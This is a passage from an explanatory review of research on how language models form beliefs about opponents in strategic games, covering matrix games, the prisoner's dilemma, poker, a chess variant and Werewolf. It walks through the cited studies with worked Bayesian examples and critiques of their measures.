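Sobotka and colleagues also tested how well Llama's activations preserve the history of the game by training probes to recover each of the opponent's earlier moves from the activations in round 15. The first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover, and those in the middle were the hardest. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

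The test leaves open whether Llama has an anchoring or recency bias, because it measured how easily a probe can read a move, not how much the move affects Llama's judgment. To judge an opponent that plays A and B with fixed probabilities, a player needs only the number of times each was played, so a model that kept a perfect count could lose track of every individual move and still hold the right belief. To demonstrate either bias, researchers would have to show the model the same moves in a different order and see whether its belief changed.

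### Good beliefs and poor moves

Language models can form accurate beliefs about an opponent and still choose poor moves. Sobotka and colleagues calculated how each model would have scored in the matrix game if it had always made the best response to its own decoded belief. In about 95% of games, it would have scored higher than it actually did. For Llama, this strategy would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Llama's actual play got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play. The models also scored lower than they would have by making the best response to their stated beliefs.

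The 95% figure counts games with any gain, however small, so a model fell short by this measure if it gave the worse move even a little probability. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they considered only each model's most probable move.

The figure also doesn't show that the models ignored what they knew about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one move should have a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A player can get those games right without any belief about the opponent, and many of the games in which the models fell short must have been of this kind. At least part of the gap is therefore a weakness in choosing moves.

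One cause is a preference for certain letters. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was B. Llama still preferred A when B was listed first.

Changing the internal beliefs that the probes read had a weak effect on the models' moves. Adding a pattern for a different opponent strategy to a model's activations brought its choices closer to the right ones for that strategy in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt affected the moves much more and reduced the preference for A, but did not consistently raise the payoffs.

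Newer models narrow this gap. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by following its stated belief in only 8.5% of two-move games, though the figure rose to 28.1% with a third move. The 95% result therefore describes older open models that had to reply with a single letter, and applying it to agents in general would be a mistake.

A model that updates its beliefs weakly can also react strongly in its behavior. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), groups of players submit numbers that must add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns how far the total is from the target. If a group of three is 30 short, each player should add about 10. If each adds 30, the group overshoots by 60. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error, while groups of language models (DeepSeek-V3 and others of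 its generation) corrected about 139%. The task measures actions rather than beliefs about the other players, but a player who forgets that the others will also adjust would overshoot in this way.

### Opponents that follow a rule

Unlike the matrix-game opponents, the two bots in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) responded to the result of each round, in a version of rock-paper-scissors. The first bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The second repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. People beat both bots. Six language models from 2024 and early 2025 beat the first by an average of 4.5 wins but lost to the second by an average of 6.4.

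The second bot is very easy to beat because it repeats its move after losing, so a player who has won one round can keep winning with the same move. But suppose a player assumes that every opponent behaves like the first bot. After winning with paper against rock, this player expects paper next and plays scissors. The second bot plays rock again and wins. It then switches to scissors, while the player expects another rock, plays paper and loses again. The player will lose every decisive round from then on by keeping this assumption, even though it wins every decisive round against the first bot.

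The models' results look like a milder version of this, though Zheng and colleagues did not measure beliefs and there could be other explanations. People often follow "winners stay, losers change", so it is sensible to assume at first that an opponent will too. It would be a mistake to keep assuming it after a string of losses. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the largest difference between its results against the two bots, with 7 more wins than the first and 20 fewer than the second. Claude 3.7, which also reasoned before it answered, finished slightly ahead of both bots.

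### Losing the right answer while reasoning

Researchers can use a model's written chain of reasoning to track how a belief forms sentence by sentence. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) did this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model from 2025. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

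The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The fourth, tit-for-tat, began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. The fifth, grim, cooperated until the model defected once, then always defected. The prompt did not name these types and showed only the ten most recent rounds. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, asked which type the opponent was and what the model would do, and read the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

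| Opponent | Type identified before reasoning | After reasoning | Probability of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped a great deal against the two opponents that never changed their move. Against the random opponent, the model usually misidentified the type but still played well, because it leaned toward defection when unsure and defection is the best response to random play. The high score against the grim opponent is less impressive than it looks, because once the model has defected and triggered permanent punishment, its best response is to keep defecting.

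Reasoning made the model play worse only against tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended on the wrong opponent type, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning. In the tenth round of one game, the model was almost certain from about the 50th to the 67th sentence of its reasoning that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat. It then went back over one of its own early defections, abandoned the right answer within a few sentences and began to favor defecting.

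The 94.6% figure overstates the model's failure. The researchers measured the model's belief after every sentence, and it often fluctuated widely, so a round counted even if the belief spiked only briefly. The model also favored tit-for-tat in about half of these rounds before it began reasoning, so in some of them it may have abandoned a lucky first guess rather than a well-supported conclusion.

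Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the failure as premature commitment. The model committed too early for the evidence it had, though not always early in its reasoning. Against tit-for-tat, its belief typically settled 88% of the way through the reasoning, later than for any other opponent. As the games went on, the model expressed less confusion and more confidence, whether or not it was right, and it seldom reconsidered a wrong belief after settling on it.

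The ten-round window makes some of these mistakes unavoidable. Suppose the window shows only mutual defection. Tit-for-tat, the grim opponent and the one that always defects would all have produced this record. If the five types were equally likely at the start, each of these three now has a probability of about one third, so a perfect Bayesian forced to name one would be wrong two times in three. The window can't explain the reversal in the tenth round, however, since all nine earlier rounds were still in view.

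The model could have learned more about its opponent by cooperating more often. The average probability it assigned to the opponent playing tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its own probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. Tit-for-tat defects in response to each defection, so the more the model defected, the more its opponent looked like one that always defects.

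A single cooperative move would tell the opponent types apart, because only tit-for-tat would copy it in the next round. This test gives up one point. If the alternatives always defect and each further round has a 70% chance of happening, as the prompt stated, the test raises the expected score when the probability of tit-for-tat exceeds about 22%, so it is worth trying at one third. Even a model that reads the record correctly can therefore keep misidentifying its opponent if it never makes such a move.

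### The argument that reasoning agents reach equilibrium anyway

As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game will approach a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, always respond optimally to those beliefs, and never rule out what their opponents actually do. The players don't need to know one another's strategies in advance.

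Language models do not respond optimally to their beliefs, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends it to agents that are less exact. Such an agent picks one possible opponent strategy at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, and plays the best response to that one. Kang shows that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss from this shortcut, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most

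D = 1 − (sum of the squared posterior probabilities)

With two candidate strategies, D is 0.5 when the agent assigns each a 50% probability, 0.18 at 90% and 10%, and 0.02 at 99% and 1%. As the agent becomes surer of its opponent's strategy, the randomness in its choices therefore stops mattering, and play approaches an equilibrium.

This guarantee assumes that the agents update by Bayes' rule and that their priors give some probability to what really happens (the "grain of truth"). Each agent considers a finite list of opponent strategies that includes the true one. With enough play, it must come to favor the true strategy or one that calls for the same responses, and it must carry out the plan it has chosen. The theorem excludes some games, including rock-paper-scissors.

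Kang cites research in which language models learn from the examples in their context much as a Bayesian would, especially when the situation is stable. The early rounds of the matrix game fit this assumption well. The later rounds fit it less well, but under-updating alone would not invalidate the theorem's argument, since an agent that always makes half the correct update needs twice as much evidence but still reaches the right conclusion. The falling correlation and a slope that keeps shrinking are more troubling, because an agent whose updates shrink fast enough may never become sure of anything. Games of 15 or 30 rounds can't settle the question, because the theorem guarantees only that play will eventually come close to equilibrium, not how many rounds that will take.

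The evidence on moves is harder to reconcile with the theorem. In Kang's account, poor choices come from uncertainty about the opponent and disappear as that uncertainty does. Llama's bias toward the letter A does not come from uncertainty, so learning more about the opponent would not remove it.

The tit-for-tat games give reason to doubt that an agent will eventually recognize its opponent. With a ten-round window, the agent loses an old round of evidence for each new one. While the agent keeps defecting, tit-for-tat also defects, so the agent can't distinguish it from an opponent that always defects. The two call for different responses, because only tit-for-tat would reward a return to cooperation.

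Play can look like an equilibrium even when a player has misjudged the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium, and if both players expect defection and defect, their predictions come true every round. An agent can therefore settle into stable play with a false belief about its opponent and earn 1 point a round when it could have earned 3 through mutual cooperation.

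This distinction mattered in Kang's own experiments, in which two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for at least 200 rounds. In one condition, the model only chose a move. In another, it predicted the opponent's next move before choosing its own. In the third, it named the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and a program simulated several possible replies and picked the best.

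By rounds 190 to 200, play matched an equilibrium in every game under all three methods, except in one game where the model simply chose a move and play never matched one. Kang then told the agents to expect a particular cooperative strategy from their opponent and measured how often they kept to it. In all five games, the rate was 0% with the first two methods and at least 99.5% with the third. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy feedback, the rate with the third method was 73% to 79%.

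The third method did well, but the prompt had made the opponent's strategy easy to guess, and the program rather than the model worked out the best reply. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognize an unfamiliar opponent unaided. It better supports having the model identify the opponent and ordinary software choose the move.

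## Guessing an opponent's hidden cards or pieces

A poker player has to judge both which cards an opponent holds and how that opponent tends to play. The player can work out how likely each hand is at the deal by counting the possible hands, and every later check, bet or raise is evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Ilanyan and Jain used two-player poker to test whether a language model changes its beliefs more in response to strong evidence than to weak evidence. They collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and compared them with two standards.

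The card-only posterior uses the cards the model can see and ignores the betting. In Texas Hold'em, for example, a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that the opponent holds one of 1,225 possible two-card hands. Six of those hands are a pair of aces, or three if the player holds one ace. The strategy-aware posterior starts from the same count and then applies Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions, which requires knowing how often the opponent would take each action with each hand.

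Llama's beliefs were slightly closer to the card-only posterior than to the one that also accounts for betting. The difference was 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. This shows which way the model leaned but not how strongly, because the two posteriors are the same when the betting reveals nothing. If most bets were uninformative, even a model that ignored every bet would produce a small difference.

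The beliefs were closer to one yardstick but still inaccurate. Llama gave weak ("trash") hands a probability of 17%, while the reference gave them 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect, a term that usually means giving evidence too much weight and the prior too little, as *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) explains. To move a belief from 66% to 17%, the evidence would have to be nine or ten times as likely with a better hand as with a weak one. Llama may have treated the betting as that informative. It may also have assumed from the start that weak hands are rare, perhaps because people who write about poker dwell on the good ones.

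Llama's belief updates during play were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the updates that Bayes' rule called for was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain describe this as "belief inertia", meaning that the updates were nearly the same size however strong the evidence was. The name is a little misleading, because the beliefs moved a great deal, though not in response to what the bets revealed.

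### The same step for every bet

An agent that always changes its belief by the same amount will over-update on some bets and under-update on others. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand one time in three and acts as the table shows. The last column is for an agent that always moves its belief 18 percentage points in the right direction.

| Opponent's action | How often with a strong hand | How often with a weak hand | Correct belief that the hand is strong | Fixed-step agent's belief |
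|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks (does not bet) | 15% | 55% | 12% | 15% |
| Makes a small bet | 45% | 40% | 36% | 51% |
| Makes a large bet | 40% | 5% | 80% | 51% |

The small bet reveals almost nothing about the hand, because this opponent makes it about as often with either kind. It should raise the agent's belief by 3 points, but the agent raises it by about six times that much. The large bet should raise the belief by 47 points, but the agent raises it by less than half that. Averaging the agent's updates would hide both errors, because the correct updates also average 18 points when weighted by how often each action occurs.

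The mistake about the large bet can be expensive. Suppose the bet equals the pot, and the agent's hand beats every weak hand and loses to every strong one. Calling risks one pot to win two, so calling is profitable if the opponent is weak more than a third of the time. The agent puts that chance at 49% and calls, but the real chance is 20%, so each such call loses 40% of a pot on average.

Llama's errors were worse than those of the agent in the table, which never updates in the wrong direction, so its updates still have a correlation of 0.76 with the correct ones. If Llama's figure of 0.06 takes direction into account, the model must often have shifted its guess toward a strong hand when it should have shifted toward a weak one, or the reverse.

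Whether a researcher reports over-updating or under-updating could then depend on the measure used. The slope used in the matrix-game experiments equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the model's updates relative to the correct ones. With a correlation of 0.06 and updates three to six times too spread out, the slope would be between 0.18 and 0.36. Judged by the slope alone, the model would seem to under-update severely, even though its typical update is several times too large.

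### What the strategy-aware yardstick assumes

The strategy-aware posterior is correct only if the opponent plays the assumed strategy. In the table, a large bet is strong evidence because the opponent seldom bluffs. Another opponent might make large bets 40% of the time whether its hand is strong or weak, and the same bet would not be evidence of a strong hand. An agent that thinks the two types of opponent are equally likely should raise its belief in a strong hand from 33% to 47%, which is closer to the fixed-step agent's 51% than to the strategy-aware posterior of 80%.

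*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) separates uncertainty about the cards from uncertainty about the opponent's strategy. Its program starts with a prior over possible strategies, updates it as it watches the opponent play, and uses the result to choose its response. A language model needs a record of earlier hands to do anything similar. In *Readable Minds* (2026), only the poker agents with persistent memory came to predict their opponents' behavior.

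A player that doesn't account for bluffing will over-update on bets. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports preliminary tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in Liar's Poker, where players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden numbers. The model calculated probabilities and expected values, but it treated each bid as highly representative of the bidder's hand. Even with correct arithmetic, it could misjudge a hand because the likelihoods it started from left out bluffs.

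Ilanyan and Jain also measured only the beliefs that Llama stated. In the Kuhn poker games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the same model's internal beliefs about an opponent's card were more accurate than its stated ones, so part of the error Ilanyan and Jain measured may have arisen when Llama put its beliefs into numbers.

### A royal piece that can change places

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested beliefs about a hidden fact in a chess variant. Each side has one royal piece, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's. The king is royal at first, but from their fourth turn players can secretly transfer royal status to any of their other pieces. They can transfer it again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model chose a move and, in the same response, gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The software logged the transfers,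 so Joshi could check every belief afterwards.

Most of the evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small 2026 model from Google, playing against a simple program. Joshi looked at captures of pieces that the model had rated at least 50% likely to be royal. Of 62 such captures, 1 took the royal piece (0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second).

These captures are a biased sample of the model's beliefs, because a piece exposed to capture is less likely to be the one its owner most needs to protect. Suppose that on each of 100 turns a model gives some piece a 60% chance of being royal, and the piece is royal on 60 of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated over those turns. Suppose also that the piece is exposed on 6 of the 60 turns when it is royal and on 24 of the 40 when it is not. If the model captures the piece whenever possible, it makes 30 captures, and only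 6 of them, or 20%, are correct.

This does not excuse the error, because the model's input shows that the piece is exposed. In the example, the model should have lowered its belief to 20% on those turns and raised it to 77% on the others. An agent that uses all the visible evidence stays calibrated even on the turns when it chooses to act, because it bases that choice on the same evidence. Measuring calibration on only those turns therefore reveals failures to use evidence, which an average over all turns can hide.

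Under the rules, a king that is still royal must get out of check, so a king that the opponent can capture has already lost its royal status. A model that captures the king while 90% sure that it is royal has missed conclusive evidence. This may have happened in some of the 62 captures.

Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's beliefs were also poor on other turns. Joshi scored all of the model's beliefs from the point where royal status could have moved, and in both batches they were less accurate than giving every remaining piece the same probability. The gap was much larger at captures, where the model's Brier score was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for equal probabilities.

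The model could infer very little about which piece was royal, because the opponent's program transferred royal status at nearly random times. Once the rules no longer settled the answer, none of the prediction methods Joshi tried reliably beat assigning equal probabilities to the pieces. With 12 pieces left, a sensible player would have given each about an 8% chance of being royal. The model's high confidence was therefore unwarranted, whether it came from over-updating on irrelevant features of the position or from a bad prior.

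Joshi argues that the problem is specific to acting on hidden information, because the high-confidence captures account for about 99% of the gap in Brier scores at captures. But the Brier score squares each error, so when a guess is wrong, 90% confidence adds 81 times as much to the score as 10% confidence. Any overconfident model's gap would be similarly concentrated in its high-confidence guesses. Joshi also notes that another benchmark ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst-calibrated of 15 models on ordinary questions, so general overconfidence is probably part of the problem.

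Stronger models did better. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 high-confidence captures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24, and in 4 of 10 when it could write longer responses. The samples are too small to rank these models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% may not be a calibration failure.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's moves also had little to do with its beliefs. On turns when it named at least two candidates for the royal piece and made a capture, 74% of the captured pieces were not on its list. In one game it assigned a 70% probability to one square and 20% to another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was royal, so the model won, and a benchmark that counts only wins would have recorded a success.

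### Tests of newer models

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), the closest later test of stated beliefs about hidden information, also used fairly small models. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five games, including two simple forms of poker and a bluffing game with dice. After each move, the researchers asked the model in a separate request what it believed the opponent was hiding. They compared its answer with the Bayesian posterior for an opponent playing a near-perfect strategy.

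On average, the models would have needed to move 25% to 29% of their probability to match this reference. With two possible cards, that is like giving one card a 55% chance when the reference gives it 80%. The models were only 16% to 29% closer to the reference than if they had assigned equal probability to every possibility. These distances measure the size of the differences but not their direction, so they do not show whether the models updated too much or too little. The reference is also exact for only one of the four opponents. For example, another opponent always bet, so its bets revealed nothing about its cards.

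Leading models have played a great deal of poker, but their results have mostly been measured in chips. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 900,000 hands between ten models from five companies without scoring any stated beliefs. Chip counts are a poor substitute for scoring beliefs, because a player can lose chips by misjudging the opponent's cards or by judging them correctly and then playing badly.

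The models' written reasoning gives some indication of which it is. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a superhuman poker program and measured their losses in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as many as a player who always folds. GPT-5.3, the best model, lost 16. Even so, the researchers concluded that the models did not seem to consider the full range of cards an opponent might hold. A model that never goes through that range could easily fail to account for how many of the possible hands are weak, as Llama seems to have done. GPT-5.3 also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits, so even its count of the remaining cards would sometimes have been wrong.

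Telling models what a bet implies may help. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) built a program that recognizes the situation and gives the model advice written by expert players. For example, if an opponent has called two bets and then checks, the advice is that a very strong hand is unlikely because the opponent would probably have raised earlier. Such advice amounts to a likelihood ratio in words. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 49% to 61% less with the system than without it. The system also gave them tables of good opening plays and restricted their choices, so better beliefs may account for only part of the gain.

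Another approach is to train the model's beliefs directly. *EpiAgent* (2026) has a model play Kuhn poker and a bargaining game against itself, guessing the other side's private information before choosing each action. Training alternates between guessing and acting. It rewards guesses for how well they predict what happens next, so it doesn't require revealing the private information. The guesses became more accurate during training, and the agent outperformed versions trained without a separate belief step. But this kind of reward favors the single guess that predicts best, so it could make a model more accurate without teaching it how confident to be.

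## Believing accusations in Werewolf

Most of the evidence in Werewolf is talk, which, unlike a bet in poker, puts no chips at risk. The game secretly divides the players into a village team and a few wolves, and only the wolves know which side everyone is on. Each night, the wolves pick a player to kill. On the village team, the doctor picks someone to protect, and the seer learns one player's true role. Each day, the survivors discuss who the wolves might be and vote on whom to expel. The village wins by removing every wolf, and the wolves win once they make up at least half of the surviving players.

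Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, had language models play Werewolf and rate how deceptive each statement by another player seemed. The doctor (61%) and the seer (55%) drew more suspicion than the wolves (53%), perhaps because both often hold back what they know. These figures are uncertain, since the paper's abstract and tables disagree. The running suspicion scores also had a recency bias by design, with the latest statement weighted at 70% and everything earlier at 30%.

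In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single accusation changes a listener's beliefs. They used seven open models to play 200 seven-player games, each with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three ordinary villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then picked out 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. Two of the researchers relabeled 150 of these and agreed with Claude on 144.

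For each message, the researchers chose one or two surviving village-team players and, for each one, gave the tested model everything that player had seen. The model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). It then saw the message and its own two ratings, and reported how far each belief had shifted, again from −3 to +3. The main experiment covered 29 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Some ran both with and without reasoning, which made 40 configurations in total.

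### What a careful listener should do

A simplified model shows when an accusation should raise suspicion of the accused. "Villager" here means anyone on the village team. Suppose villagers and wolves both accuse any given villager at rate r, villagers accuse any given wolf at rate 2r, and wolves never accuse each other. Let q be the probability that the accuser is a villager.

If the target is a wolf, the accusation has a probability of 2r from a villager and 0 from a wolf, or 2qr overall. If the target is a villager, it has a probability of r whoever the accuser is. So

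likelihood ratio against the target = 2qr / r = 2q

The accusation should raise suspicion of the target only if q exceeds one half. If q is below one half, the accusation should lower suspicion, because the accuser is probably a wolf and wolves don't accuse their partners.

The accusation is also evidence about the accuser. If t is the probability that the target is a wolf, a villager makes this accusation with probability r(1 + t) and a wolf with probability r(1 − t). So

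likelihood ratio in the accuser's favor = (1 + t) / (1 − t)

At the start of a game, a villager knows that two of the six other players are wolves, so t is one third and this ratio is 2. (The table treats the two players' roles as independent, which is only approximately true.)

| Chance that the accuser is a villager | Likelihood ratio against the target | Suspicion of the target, starting from 33% | Chance that the accuser is a villager, after the accusation |
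|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 47% | 95% |
| 67% | 1.33 | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 17% | 33% |

In this model, accusing someone always makes the accuser look less suspicious, because wolves are willing to accuse fewer players and so make fewer accusations than villagers. If wolves instead accuse villagers at twice the ordinary rate, they make as many accusations overall as villagers do, and an accusation is no evidence about the accuser's role. The listener should then suspect the target more only if q exceeds two thirds.

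### How the models' beliefs moved

Yang and colleagues grouped the results by how the model had rated the accuser beforehand. Trusted accusers had a rating of −3 or −2, and distrusted ones had +2 or +3. The table gives the average shifts for the smallest and largest open models and for six closed models that the researchers tested in a preliminary experiment: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller model from each company. Positive numbers mean more suspicion.

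| Accuser | Target: up to 4B | Target: 30B and above | Target: closed models | Accuser: up to 4B | Accuser: 30B and above | Accuser: closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted villager | +0.78 | +0.96 | +0.63 | −0.55 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Trusted wolf | +0.72 | +1.00 | +0.81 | −0.58 | −0.43 | −0.55 |
| Neutral villager | +0.72 | +0.72 | +0.35 | −0.46 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| Neutral wolf | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.05 | −0.48 | −0.25 | +0.43 |
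| Distrusted villager | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.46 | −0.97 | +0.39 | +1.14 |
| Distrusted wolf | +0.30 | −0.12 | −0.62 | −0.56 | +0.47 | +0.87 |

Across all 40 open configurations, an accusation from a trusted player raised suspicion of the target by 0.94 if the accuser was honest and by 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. The smallest models also became more suspicious of the target when they had just rated the accuser as a probable wolf, and they then trusted that accuser more. When a distrusted wolf made the accusation, the largest open models became slightly less suspicious of the target, as the 2q rule requires, and the closed models' suspicion fell much more.

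When the closed models wrongly distrusted a villager, an accusation by that villager made them suspect the villager even more (+1.14) and the target less (−0.46). A distrusted villager who correctly accuses a wolf may therefore help the wolf. Under the simplified model, it makes sense to suspect the target less, but suspecting the villager more would make sense only if wolves make more accusations than villagers.

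Wolves could exploit the reversal too. When a distrusted wolf accused its own partner, the largest open models' suspicion of the partner fell by 0.29. The 2q rule has the same weakness because it assumes that wolves never accuse each other. Yang and colleagues' separate averages for true and false accusations imply that about one in ten of the wolves' accusations targeted the other wolf.

### What counts as an error

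A listener who mistakenly trusts a wolf can still be rational in taking its accusation seriously. If the listener trusts an honest and a dishonest accuser equally and finds their messages equally convincing, its judgment should shift by the same amount for both. The near-identical 0.94 and 0.96 are therefore what a consistent listener would produce. If the trust was unwarranted, the listener made that mistake earlier in the game.

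The size of the shift is harder to judge because the ratings are not probabilities. If the seven levels stand for evenly spaced probabilities from 0% to 100%, a shift of 0.94 levels is about 16 percentage points. The correct shift in the simplified model is 14 points when q is 90% and suspicion starts at 33%, so with evenly spaced levels, the language models moved by about the right amount.

The models may have updated too little. The averages for true and false accusations imply that around two thirds of the players whom honest accusers named were wolves. With two wolves among five or six other players, honest players must have accused wolves three or four times as readily as villagers, rather than twice as readily. By the same calculation, the correct rise would then be 24 to 31 points. The benchmark therefore gives no clear evidence that models over-update on accusers they trust.

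The case for calling a shift an error is stronger when the model distrusts the accuser. A small model that rates a player as a probable wolf and still follows that player's accusation is not using its own rating. Following may still do less harm than it seems to, because many of the players the smallest models distrusted may have been honest. Those models' ratings separated wolves from villagers by only 0.80 points, compared with 2.01 for the closed models.

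The wording of an accusation also mattered. Across the open models, an outright accusation from a wolf raised suspicion of the target by 0.74, while a more tentative one raised it by 0.30. A firm statement from a villager might mean that the seer has checked the target, but a wolf can easily sound certain too. A listener should therefore give firmness extra weight only if honest players are firmer when they are right.

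Yang and colleagues warn that showing a model its earlier ratings may anchor it. Asking for those ratings could also have made the models more careful, because it prompted them to consider whether they trusted the accuser just before they read the accusation. An agent in an ordinary game might consider this less.

### Why accusing someone clears the accuser

The open models usually became less suspicious of a player who made an accusation. People can react the same way. Kennedy and Schweitzer (2018), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, found that observers trusted a person more for accusing someone of unethical behavior, provided they thought the accuser wanted to defend moral norms rather than gain something. In Werewolf, every player gains from getting opponents expelled, so an accusation is poor evidence of integrity. The models may have learned to associate accusations with integrity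 from ordinary writing about people, then applied that association to a game where it doesn't fit.

A listener also has good reason to trust an accuser more when the accusation is plausible. In the simplified model, the ratio in the accuser's favor is 1.2 if the target had a 10% chance of being a wolf, but 3 if the chance was 50%. The larger open models seem to make this distinction. When they were neutral about an honest accuser, models of 30B and above lowered their suspicion of the accuser by 0.76 if the target was a wolf and by 0.45 if not. True wolves had usually attracted more suspicion already, so accusations against them were more plausible. The smallest models lowered their suspicion by about the same amount in both cases.

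Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people also adjust both their trust in a speaker and their belief in the speaker's claim. Participants rated a speaker as more reliable after the speaker made a claim they expected. They also believed a claim about, say, a cough remedy more when it came from a reliable source like a nurse, and less when it came from an unreliable one like a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief rose by an average of 1.8 points for reliable sources and fell by 0.7 for unreliable ones in the first experiment. In a repeat, it rose by 2.2 and fell by 1.7.

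The drop is larger than some theories of testimony allow. In one Bayesian model that Collins and colleagues tested, an unreliable source's claims are random, so they shouldn't change a listener's beliefs. In another, a source can be "anti-reliable", meaning its claims are evidence for the opposite. The 2q rule treats a wolf as anti-reliable because it has a motive to mislead. A drug addict has no obvious motive to be wrong about coughs, so the participants may have over-updated.

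### Separating the source from the message

To weigh an accusation properly, a listener has to judge the source and the message, then combine the two judgments. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found that models can judge a source reasonably well and still not use that judgment. They asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5 (2025), questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a particular news site had given another number and asked again. That number was either the true answer or two or three times too high or low, and the 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable.

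When two sites made the same claim, the models shifted their judgments more for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at taking the source into account.

Asking the models to rate the site first helped. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' measured reliability, so the ratings were partly accurate. The size of the models' updates then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with measured reliability. The problem was therefore partly that the models misjudged the sites and partly that they failed to apply their own judgments. This supports the suspicion that Yang and colleagues' models gave more weight to trust because they had just rated the accuser.

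Models can also fail to use what they know about a message's content. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which one person disagreed with the others about a figure. In one version, that person reported an impossibly narrow margin of error. All six models nearly always spotted the flaw when they reviewed the claim alone, but impossible statistics often persuaded them in the conversation. Averaged over three topics, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. However, one topic's flaw was so technical that models rarely found it even in isolation.

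Warnings mostly made the models distrust both good and bad statistics. When Pradhan and Goley told Claude Opus 4.5 exactly what to check, the weight it gave to the dissenting source fell from about 0.7 in both cases, by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones. A Werewolf agent told to be skeptical could similarly start to ignore honest accusers.

### Claims from experts

Models respond strongly to the word "expert", even when they hardly distinguish between news sites. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered. They attributed the same answers to experts, friends or other language models, and half of these answers were wrong. On reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts had supposedly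 given it, but 16.0% of the time when nine language models had. Without any advice, they were wrong on 10% to 12% of the questions.

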